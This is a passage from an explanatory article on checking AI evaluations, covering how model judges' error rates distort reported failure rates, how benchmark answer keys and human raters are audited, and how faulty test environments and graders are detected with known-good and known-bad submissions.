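# Second-order measurement in AI evaluation: how evaluators check their judges, labels and instruments

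## What a reported failure rate rests on

Second-order measurement means measuring the errors in a measuring process. In AI evaluation, the first-order result is usually a rate. A company or research group runs a system on a set of tasks, a person or program judges whether each outcome is acceptable, and the share of unacceptable outcomes is reported as the system's failure rate. The second-order task is to find out how often those judgments are wrong, whether the tasks resemble the uses the rate should cover, and how much any errors or mismatches change the rate.

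Language models now make many of the decisions behind a reported failure rate, which has made checking those decisions more pressing. A judge is a language model that decides whether another system's output is a failure, or how good it is. Judges are cheap and can read far more than a panel of people could. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that evaluators often treat a judge's raw output as a direct measurement of quality, and commonly report it without a correction or a confidence interval. Official guidance is new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, and wrote in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

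Other fields have checked their instruments for much longer than AI evaluation has. Medical tests miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people, and Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, present the measures of these errors as basic knowledge for medical researchers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the correction they apply to AI judges back to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 showed how to adjust an estimate of a disease's prevalence for the test's errors. Manufacturers use measurement system analysis, in which several operators repeatedly measure the same parts with the same gauge so that an engineer can separate real differences among the parts from the variation that the gauge and operators add.

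### A support assistant and its 4.0%

In an invented example, a company tests a support assistant on 10,000 conversations, and a model judge flags 400 of them (4.0%) as failures. Experts have labeled a separate set of 500 conversations, 200 as failures and 300 as acceptable. The judge flags 170 of the failures and 9 of the acceptable conversations. The assistant may launch only if its true failure rate is below 2.5%.

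The 4.0% is the share of conversations in one batch to which one judge gave a particular verdict. Taken at face value, it means the assistant does not launch. But the launch rule is about what will happen to customers, and predicting that from the batch takes several steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

### From the customers to the count

A failure rate is the probability that the system fails on one task drawn from a stated population of uses. Software engineers describe such a population with an operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over a system's inputs, giving the relative frequency of each in actual operation. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability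 of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The paper restates this for language models as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without a failure. So if the assistant fails in exactly 2.5% of conversations, and conversations are independent, a customer who uses it for ten conversations has a 78% chance of seeing no failures (0.975 to the tenth power).

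The profile can matter more than the system. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recounts a result from the evaluation of that framework, of which he is a co-author: GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Users who bring four tasks from the easier set for every one from the harder would see it fail about 16% of the time. With the mix reversed, the failure rate is about 38%, and nothing about the model has changed. (Both mixes are assumptions; the ones in the original evaluation were illustrative too.)

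The company can't test on the whole population, so it uses a sample. The 10,000 conversations might come from old support logs, be written by staff, or be generated with another model playing the customer. Zhao points out that logs can underrepresent important groups and that privacy rules limit what they hold. Two customers may also word the same request differently. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. This is evidence of how much wording can matter, but it doesn't show how often real users use the formats that lower accuracy.

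The sampled task then runs inside a test environment, which is everything between the system and its score except the judge and the labels. This includes prompts, tools, the simulated world, time limits and graders, which are programs such as unit tests or an answer matcher that decide whether an output passes. If the simulated customer gives up after six messages but real customers usually persist to ten, some conversations will count as failures even though the assistant would have resolved them with real customers.

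In this example, the environment's output is a transcript, and the company needs a rule for what counts against the assistant. A failure is an outcome that does not meet the stated requirement, so the company must set the requirement before it can count failures. For Zhao, whether passing a billing dispute to a human is a failure depends on the specification, which must also define how to classify conversations that the customer abandons. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and escalates to a person, and would record a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. Two companies with identical transcripts could publish quite different failure rates because they applied different rules, even if both calculated correctly.

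Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe this step with a framework from political science. It starts with a background concept (everything people might mean by "bad support") and moves to a systematized concept (an explicit definition), then to a measurement instrument, such as a classifier, a scoring rule or a set of guidelines for annotators, and finally to the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what the instrument measures. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a measurement captures the quantity its users take it to capture. One of the tests they list, content validity, is whether the instrument covers all the relevant parts of the definition. A rubric that looks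 for wrong refunds but ignores leaks of account data would do badly on this test.

Zhao uses the software-testing term "oracle" for whatever procedure decides that a failure has occurred. He treats it as a measurement process separate from the system under test, because it can miss a failure or report one that didn't happen. If the company rewrites the judge's rubric, the measured failure rate may change even though the assistant hasn't. He would therefore give the judge and its rubric their own version numbers, separate from the service's.

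To find out how the oracle errs, the company needs to compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts that evaluators treat as true when they check a judge or grader. A reference label can itself be wrong, and checking it requires a further standard. The 500 conversations with expert labels form a calibration set, a set of items that have both a reference label and the judge's verdict. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 300, or 3%. Consistency is how closely results agree when someone repeats the measurement or changes the judge. A judge that flags every conversation is perfectly consistent but can't tell failures from acceptable outputs. Measurement textbooks call consistency "reliability", which is confusing here because Zhao uses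 that word for a property of the assistant.

Evaluators count failures only after all these steps, and the count can differ from the judge's verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study by three employees of the company Lumivate, examined the firm's own ordering agent, which takes food and drink orders in conversation. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The zero arose mostly from how the system handled the judge's findings. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug on 125. Its rubric had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the state of the cart ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the rubric scores. It failed a conversation only when the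 agent crashed or returned nothing, or when a hard-coded check tripped. The study covers one firm's product on computer-generated conversations, and the 23 defects do not correspond to 23 failed conversations, so no failure rate follows from it.

The last step is to put an interval around the count, and the usual formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If hundreds of them concern the same outage, they carry less information than the same number of independent conversations would, and the formula makes the interval too narrow.

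### The observation equation

The judge's two error rates determine how a true failure rate turns into a flagged one. Take 10,000 conversations and suppose that 250 of them, 2.5%, are real failures. A judge with 85% sensitivity flags 212.5 of those on average. It also flags 3% of the 9,750 acceptable conversations, another 292.5. The expected total is 505 flags, a flagged rate of 5.05%. In general, every flag falls either on a failure or on an acceptable conversation, so

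flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Lee and colleagues derive this equation from the law of total probability, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. The papers differ in which verdict they count as positive. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write the equation for failures, as here. Lee and colleagues and Fiedler write it for correct answers, so in their notation the support assistant's judge would have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 85%.

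With the running example's numbers the equation becomes: flagged rate = 3% + 0.82 × true rate. The 0.82 is sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, a quantity known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. These are the flags to expect in 10,000 conversations at various true rates:

| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Acceptable conversations flagged | Flagged rate |
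|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 1.0% | 85 | 297 | 3.8% |
| 2.5% | 212.5 | 292.5 | 5.05% |
| 4.0% | 340 | 288 | 6.3% |
| 20.0% | 1,700 | 240 | 19.4% |

The company's 4.0% flag rate shouldn't be compared directly with the 2.5% launch limit, which applies to actual failures. An assistant that never failed would still collect about 300 flags, giving it a reported failure rate of 3.0%, above the limit. If the judge's error rates are right, most of the company's 400 flags are false alarms. An assistant exactly at the limit would be flagged about 5% of the time, so the observed 4.0% is, if anything, encouraging. Solving for the true failure rate gives about 1.2%, with an uncertainty that depends heavily on those nine false alarms.

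The flagged rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues work out the true failure rate at which the error changes direction, which is 16.7% for this judge. Below that, the flagged rate is too high; above it, the flagged rate is too low because missed failures outnumber false alarms. When failures are rare, false alarms usually outnumber missed failures because there are so many acceptable conversations that could be wrongly flagged. But a judge with poor sensitivity and almost no false alarms would understate the failure rate even when that rate is low, which is more dangerous for a launch decision.

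The equation holds exactly for the judge's error rates on the conversations under test. The company has only estimates from 500 other conversations, and it would need data to tell whether the judge errs at the same rates in both sets.

### What a larger test can do

Running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of the flagged rate but does not change the gap between the flagged rate and the true rate. If the judge flags 4.0% of 10,000 independent conversations, the ordinary 95% interval around the flagged rate runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%. If the judge still flags 4.0% of 100,000, the interval narrows to between 3.9% and 4.1%, and with a million it is within 0.04 percentage points of 4.0%. The interval is for the flagged rate, the left-hand side of the observation equation. The gap does not change because no term on the right-hand side contains the number of conversations.

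Fiedler makes the same point in terms of estimation: the share of positive verdicts estimates the probability that the judge returns one, which equals the true rate for every system only if the judge is perfect. A bigger test can therefore be more misleading in practice, because it narrows the interval without correcting the judge's errors. An interval of 3.96% to 4.04% looks more certain than one of 3.6% to 4.4%, but both exclude the true rate if the judge's measured error rates are anywhere near right. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Zero flags in 100 conversations gives a 95% interval of 0% to 3.7% for how often their gate fires, but that interval doesn't measure how often their agent goes wrong.

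Adding test conversations still helps because it reduces one source of uncertainty. But Lee and colleagues note that with a very large test set, the width of a corrected interval depends only on the size of the calibration set. Each item added to that set takes an expert's time.

### What a reliability claim has to name

Even with a perfect judge, a failure rate would depend on whose failures the company counted. Zhao argues that reliability depends on both the software and how people use it. Two customers can run the same version, and one may constantly send the kind of request that triggers a fault while the other never does. They may also want different things, so an answer one accepts may be a failure for the other. On this view, a reliability figure without named users and conditions has no definite meaning. Pan and colleagues, drawing on industrial engineering, similarly argue that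 a reliability claim needs a failure definition, an operating envelope (the intended users, inputs, tools and conditions) and documented evidence, and that the evidence lapses when those conditions materially change. They add that incident reports can't yield a failure rate unless somebody also recorded how much the system was used.

This affects which tests can support a launch. Testers who want to find faults deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases, because they learn little from a test that triggers no failure. Zhao contrasts this with acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in service. He cites Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single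 fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A product with many discovered faults can therefore be more reliable than one with few.

So if the support assistant's 10,000 conversations came from a suite of tricky cases, the 4.0% would describe the suite, and even perfect correction for the judge's errors would give only the failure rate on tricky cases. A tester who knows how much more often each kind of case appears in the suite than in service can partly correct for this by reweighting the results, which is called importance sampling. This requires a trustworthy operational profile, and, as Zhao warns, reweighting cannot account for kinds of use that the suite left out.

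Zhao gives the example of a customer-support service that answers billing questions. For customers with a stated operational profile, a given version of the service is accepted for a billing-dispute conversation only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure is below 2.5%, a figure he stresses is hypothetical. Over many repeated tests, the procedure used to calculate such a bound would put it at or above the true probability at least 95% of the time. Severe failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or telling the customer that a dispute is resolved when it is not. The decision holds only for a stated period and within stated limits on change.

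Zhao then supposes an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit but the upper bound is above it, so the evidence does not support acceptance, although it does not prove that the service is too unreliable either. The bound has to account for the oracle's errors as well as sampling error. Zhao proposes that experts assess a subset of conversations while rules or a model judge label the rest, and that the analyst include the judge's estimated errors when calculating the bound. Adding more judges cannot replace the experts, because agreement between judges does not reveal a bias they share.

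## Checking the reference labels and the people who write them

Any estimate of a judge's errors treats someone's verdicts as correct. When the judge flags 9 of the 300 conversations that experts labeled acceptable, the company counts nine false alarms. But an expert who skimmed a long transcript may have missed a real failure, in which case the company has recorded a correct flag as an error. Benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models, have the same weakness, because a model that answers a question correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong.

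A few wrong labels barely change the reported failure rate of a model that fails a third of the time, but they can account for most of the reported failures of a model that rarely fails. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model truly fails 5. If the model answers all 20 miskeyed questions correctly and its 5 failures are on other questions, the evaluator will count 25 failures. The reported failure rate is then 2.5% instead of 0.5%, and four in five of the reported failures are errors in the key. Under the same assumptions, a model that truly fails 10 questions would have 30 reported failures. It fails twice as often as the first model, but its reported rate is only a fifth higher.

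### Running a label audit

In a label audit, reviewers label some of the items again and compare the new labels with the old. If they choose the items at random, the share of wrong labels in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole set, but they have to check many items to find a few errors. A random 200 of the 1,000 questions would contain about four of the wrong keys, and that result would be compatible with anything from about 6 to 50 wrong keys overall (a 95% interval of 0.6% to 5%).

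Reviewers find far more errors per hour by checking the questions where strong models disagree with the answer key. Suppose the models disagree with the key on 60 of 1,000 questions, and the reviewers confirm that 18 of those keys are wrong. They have now found most of the errors, but they can't know that without also checking a random sample of the other 940 questions. If they check 200 of these and find no errors, the error rate there could still be as high as about 1.5%, or about 14 more wrong keys. The total would then be between 18 and about 32.

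The reviewers should work blind, answering each question without seeing the key, the models' answers or the reason the question was selected. A reviewer who reads a fluent argument that the key is wrong before forming her own view no longer gives independent evidence. Shuffling the disputed questions in with the random ones helps, since a reviewer who knows that every item is disputed will find more to object to. Two people should label each item separately.

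When the new labels differ from the key or from each other, a third expert has to read all the answers, look up the evidence, and write down a decision with a reason. The expert must be able to conclude that a question has no single right answer. The team should decide how to count such cases before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose the rule that gives the error rate it wants.

The audit should then report errors by type, because the types need different repairs. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, distinguish wrong solutions from badly written questions. One arithmetic problem gives 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key says 2, an error the reviewers could correct. The team removed questions that could not be repaired, such as a problem about cattle that begins with ten stalls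 and ends with twenty, a question about whether a baby is wearing socks when the photograph doesn't show this, and a question about a curve whose equations are missing.

For labels that say "failure" or "acceptable", the audit should also report separately how often experts label acceptable conversations as failures and how often they label failures as acceptable. If an expert labels an acceptable conversation as a failure and the judge correctly passes it, the judge appears to have missed a failure, which lowers its measured sensitivity. If the expert labels a failure as acceptable and the judge correctly flags it, the judge's measured false-alarm rate goes up.

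Reviewers make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed high-school mathematics questions, 100 of which had already been re-annotated for MMLU-Redux, an earlier review of the exam-style benchmark MMLU. The two teams disagreed on one of these 100 questions, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One mistake in 100 is a good record, but it matters if the audit is meant to detect an error rate of 2%.

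### Rechecking only the failures

One shortcut is to recheck only the questions that the model got wrong. This works in the example above. The team rereads the 25 reported failures, finds that 20 have wrong keys, removes them and arrives at the true figure of 5.

Rechecking only the failures gives the right count here only because the model never repeated one of the key's errors. Suppose instead that the model gives the key's wrong answer on 3 of the 20 miskeyed questions, perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the question's author or because its training data included the published key. The model now gets 8 questions wrong, but the evaluator counts 22 failures (the 5 from before, plus the 17 where the model was right and the key was wrong). The team rechecks those 22, removes the 17 and reports 5. It misses the other three because they were counted among the 978 passes, which nobody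 rechecked.

The shortcut is therefore biased toward fewer failures, because reviewers who see only reported failures can remove them from the count but can't add any. A company would have the same problem if it asked experts to reread only the 400 conversations its judge had flagged. The experts would clear the false alarms but find none of the failures the judge had missed.

Comparisons between models also become unfair if a developer contests the key wherever its own model lost a mark and nobody does this for a rival's model, because the rival's model still loses marks for correct answers. The recheck greatly overstates the key's error rate, too. Of the 25 answers rechecked, 20 (80%) were wrong, compared with 2% of the whole key.

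Checking the failures of many models reduces the bias. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several leading models failed, so they could miss a label error only if all the models agreed with the key. They acknowledge that this can happen, for example when every model reads an ambiguous question the way the question's author did, and they call their error counts a lower bound. They could have estimated how many errors they missed by checking a random sample of the questions that every model passed.

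### What audits of answer keys have found

Researchers were checking reference labels before language models were used as judges. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues identified label errors in widely used machine-learning benchmarks and found that many such errors in a benchmark can lead people to select the worse model. For MMLU-Redux, published in 2024, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review a subset of MMLU by hand.

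Vendrow and colleagues were interested in benchmarks that researchers had stopped using. Once leading models score around 95%, researchers commonly call a benchmark "saturated", put the remaining errors down to noise in the labels and move on to something harder. The team took fifteen such benchmarks, in most cases a random subset of each, cleaned them and then counted how many errors models made before and after. These are the results for two sets of arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K) and for Winograd WSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to:

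| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Relabeled | Average errors per model, before | Average errors per model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions and answer keys produced about three-quarters of the reported errors on SVAMP, so the conventional view was mostly right about that benchmark. They produced about half of the errors on GSM8K and only a tenth on Winograd WSC. Evaluators could not have worked out these shares from the scores alone. The models, current in January 2025, really were failing at some elementary tasks. For example, when given a sentence saying that a pen had been a bad thing to stir coffee with because "it got full of ink", most of them answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

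The GSM8K row also shows that a benchmark can have more bad questions than undeserved failures. The reviewers removed or relabeled 27 questions, 9% of the sample, but the average model's error count fell by only about five, so the average model had given the answer in the key on most of the 27. Subtracting 27 from each model's failures would give a negative number for most models.

Cleaning also changes the kinds of questions a benchmark represents. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable on a type of task if it nearly always answers correctly when the question is clear and unambiguous. This is sensible to measure, but it requires removing unclear questions. They removed 352 of 600 from a benchmark of questions about images. Customers who write to a support assistant aren't always clear, and a failure rate on cleaned questions has little bearing on how the assistant handles a muddled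 message.

Harder benchmarks have turned out to have less accurate answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 questions written by subject experts from around the world and intended to be at the limit of human knowledge. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its own agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced" cases in which the verdict depended on interpretation. The error rate is therefore about 30% if the nuanced cases are counted as correct and about 50% if they are counted as errors.

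Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the exam, then ran its own check and got 18%, or 25% when it counted expert disagreement differently. Both parties had some interest in the result, because FutureHouse sells the kind of tool it used and Scale AI was defending its own work. Even the lowest of these figures is high for an answer key. None of them covers the mathematics or humanities questions, so they can't be applied to all 2,500 questions.

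There are two plausible reasons why the key was so poor. The first is that experts spent only a few minutes reviewing each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The second, which Ríos emphasizes, is that the exam's makers selected questions that the best models of the time would fail. A question with a wrong key easily meets that criterion, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can solve 90% of the sound ones, then keeping only the questions the models fail leaves 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The filter alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 34%. Rechecking only the failures selects for wrong keys in the same way, but this filter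 keeps them in the exam.

FrontierMath needed an even larger correction. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its several hundred unpublished problems, and a typical one takes a specialist hours to solve. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. The institute released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The share was 38% among the 50 hardest problems, so the errors weren't confined to one level of difficulty.

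backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an outside index of the institute's posts, summarizes the effect: scores went up and the rankings of models stayed broadly similar. That is what one would expect if the faulty problems cost every model about the same number of marks. For somebody who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics, the first version had worked tolerably well. For somebody who wanted to know how often a model fails, it had been badly misleading. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the new version as showing a significant increase in AI mathematical ability, but where an existing model's score rose between versions, the model was no better than before. The old key had understated it.

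These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each team defined errors and searched for them differently, but they do give a sense of the scale. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimate that two small models fail on 0.025% and 0.061% of the variants of a single arithmetic problem, or about 250 and 610 failures per million questions. An answer key with one error per thousand answers would add up to 1,000 false failures per million, and none of the audits above found a hand-made key anywhere near that accurate. Kim and colleagues generate their questions by filling templates with new names and numbers, so a reviewer can check one formula instead of a million answers, though a mistake in the formula would affect every question. Vendrow and colleagues likewise found few or no faults in the logic benchmarks, which programs had generated. Programs that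 grade answers can also be faulty. For example, unit tests in coding benchmarks can reject correct solutions.

### What agreement between raters measures

No formula can generate the right verdict on a support conversation, so people have to write the labels. A common check on those people is to have two of them rate the same items and see how often they agree. Suppose each flags 50 of 1,000 conversations as failures, and 20 conversations get a flag from both:

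| | Rater B flags | Rater B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rater A accepts | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Rater A and Rater B give the same verdict on 940 of 1,000 conversations, so their raw agreement is 94%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from conversations that neither flagged. When Rater A flags a conversation, Rater B also flags it only 40% of the time.

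Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would arise by chance. If each rater had flagged 5% of the conversations at random, both would have flagged 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05) and both would have accepted 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), for a chance agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters actually cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

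A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The estimate is imprecise because it rests mainly on the 80 conversations that at least one rater flagged. The usual large-sample 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random. Here the observed disagreement is 6% and the expected disagreement is about 9.5%, so alpha is also 0.37. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, with skipped items, and with scales on which a one-point disagreement should count for less than a four-point one. For two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, the choice between them makes little difference.

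Raw agreement and kappa both depend on how common failures are, as well as on the raters. Take two raters who each catch 85% of failures, wrongly flag 3% of acceptable conversations, and make their mistakes independently. If half the conversations are failures, their raw agreement is 84% and their kappa is 0.68. If 2.5% are failures, their raw agreement rises to 94% but their kappa drops to 0.34, even though their error rates are the same. A rule requiring a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept these raters on the first set and reject them on the second, so such a threshold means little without the failure rate at which it applies.

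These figures also don't show how the raters disagree. Suppose Rater A flags only 20 conversations and Rater B flags those same 20 plus another 60. Raw agreement is still 94%, alpha is unchanged and kappa is 0.38. The two raters may agree about which conversations are worst and differ only in how strict they are, in which case a clearer rule about where to draw the line might remove the disagreement. In the original case, each rater flagged 30 conversations that the other accepted, and moving one person's threshold wouldn't fix that. Only the full table shows the difference, which is a good reason to publish it along with kappa.

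Kappa and alpha measure only consistency. Low values are a warning that the labels of at least one rater can't be taken as the truth, but high values don't make the labels right, since two raters who follow the same mistaken guideline can reach a kappa of 1. (Some statistical methods try to infer the truth from several raters' verdicts without a key, but they have to make assumptions about how the raters' errors are related.)

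### Why raters disagree

When kappa is low, evaluators usually hire more raters or take a majority vote. Whether either helps depends on why the raters disagree.

Raters sometimes make careless mistakes. A tired rater may know that revealing account details is a failure but miss the account number in a conversation's ninth message. If she sees the same conversation again a week later, she will probably get it right. Adding raters works well against this kind of error because different people tend to lose concentration in different places. If three raters each err on 5% of items, independently of each other, the majority verdict is wrong on only about 0.7%.

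Showing raters the same item twice won't reveal missing expertise. A rater who doesn't know the company's refund policy will confidently accept the same wrong refund advice both times. Colleagues with the same training will probably accept it too, making the vote unanimous but wrong and kappa high. The company can detect this only by bringing in somebody who knows the policy, or by making raters look it up and cite it. Experts' labels need checking too. The people who wrote the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity’s Last Exam* were supposed to be experts, but FutureHouse found contradictions when it compared their answers with published evidence.

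In other cases, two careful, informed raters still disagree, for instance about whether handing a billing dispute to a human is a failure. Each can point to wording in the instructions that supports her verdict, and more evidence about the conversation won't resolve the disagreement. A majority vote would make a policy decision depend on who happened to be rating that day. The company should instead settle the point in the instructions or record that the instructions allow both verdicts.

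An audit can sort disagreements into these groups with fairly little effort. The reviewers return a sample of disputed items to the original raters without showing them their earlier verdicts, ask for written reasons, and send any items still in dispute to a specialist. The sorting will be imperfect because a specialist can mistake her own preference for a fact about the case. But it can still help a team decide whether to pay for more raters, which is worthwhile if most of the disagreements are careless errors but wasteful if most come from conflicting readings of the rubric.

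### Items with more than one defensible label

A single rater may think that two different verdicts are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They trace it to missing context (the rater can't tell whether a remark is an insult or a joke between friends) and to incomplete definitions of words like "toxic" or "helpful". Rating forms often obscure it by making the rater pick one answer, which researchers call forced choice. A form can instead ask for a response set, meaning every verdict that could reasonably apply.

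Forcing raters to choose a single verdict loses information. Suppose 20% of raters label a conversation a failure and 80% label it acceptable. Perhaps each rater is sure of their label, or perhaps 60% are sure the conversation is acceptable and the other 40% think both verdicts are defensible and toss a coin. The labels are the same in both cases, but in the second no rater thinks the conversation is clearly a failure. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, under their model of how people choose, nobody can recover the response sets (the verdicts each rater finds defensible) from forced-choice labels unless the instructions tell raters exactly what to pick when more than one verdict fits.

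This can lead a company to choose the wrong judge. Take 1,000 conversations, of which human raters consider 850 clearly acceptable, 50 clearly failures and 100 defensible either way. When forced to choose, the humans label those 100 acceptable. Judge A sorts the conversations into the same three groups, but labels the 100 as failures when forced to choose. It agrees with the humans on 90% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.46. Judge B labels the 100 as the humans do, but misses 30 of the 50 clear failures. It agrees with the humans on 97%, with a kappa of 0.56. Judge B scores higher on both measures, so the company would pick it even though it misses most of the clear failures. If the company had asked for response sets, Judge A would have matched the humans on all 1,000 conversations.

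The numbers in that example are invented, but Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They used each of the common measures of agreement to select a judge, then checked how well that judge did a practical job, such as filtering out bad content or estimating how common it is. Selecting by forced-choice agreement produced judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

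An earlier version of the paper compared eight models as judges. On a toxicity task, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against the response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. On a task about the fluency of summaries, one common measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. On other tasks, the usual measures did identify the best judge.

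The word "best" here depends on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only forced-choice labels from humans, so Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the humans' response sets. They assumed that a certain share of the people who picked the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one, and they repeated the analysis for a range of shares. They took the range from the models, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. On the fluency task this share was 10% for one model and 53% for another, so the judges clearly differ in how they handle borderline items. The analysis assumes that human raters fall in the same range. The 31% is therefore better evidence that forced choice can seriously mislead than of how much it misleads in a typical evaluation.

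The simplest remedy is to add a "could be either" option to the form and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. This makes the task fully specified in Guerdan and colleagues' sense. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing, item by item, how often humans and the judge include each verdict. This is more work for raters, who have to consider every option instead of stopping at the first one that fits.

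Guerdan and colleagues argue that the person who uses the results should decide how to treat the borderline items. In the example of 1,000 conversations, the failure rate is 5% if the 100 borderline cases count as acceptable and 15% if they count as failures. A company filtering out abuse might want the stricter reading, while one measuring whether customers got an answer might not. With forced-choice labels, the raters have already made this decision, probably without noticing, and each may have made it differently.

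A team that already has thousands of forced-choice labels doesn't have to start again. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how raters turn one into the other, and judges selected with that estimate did almost as well as those selected with complete response sets. This relies on raters handling borderline items roughly the same way throughout a task, which the team can check by collecting a second batch. If the team can't get any new ratings, Guerdan and colleagues suggest keeping the full split of human votes on each item instead of reducing it to a majority label, and choosing the judge whose split over repeated runs is closest to it.

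## Checking the test environment and its graders

Careful labeling can't fix a test whose environment is broken. Suppose the support assistant issues refunds through a simulated payment system that sometimes confirms a refund without recording it. Experts who read the transcript will see a polite reply and a confirmed refund, and will label the conversation acceptable. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a similar fault in MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) work with clinical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the environment confirms the change but its code never makes it, and the grader uses the confirmation as its evidence. The maintainers had documented that the environment doesn't make these changes, but the agent's instructions don't mention it.

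### Submissions with a known verdict

Evaluators can find many such faults cheaply by running the environment on submissions whose correct verdict they already know, before they test any system. A known-good submission, often called a positive control, must pass. A known-bad one, a negative control, must fail. ("Positive" here refers to a submission that works, not to a flagged failure.)

The simplest known-bad submission is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried one on τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and updates a database. It passed 38% of the airline tasks. The tasks it passed are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts them as solved if the database is unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o, which attempted the tasks,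 passed 35%. An unchanged database is the right result for an impossible request, but the grader also needs to check that the agent looked up the rule and told the customer.

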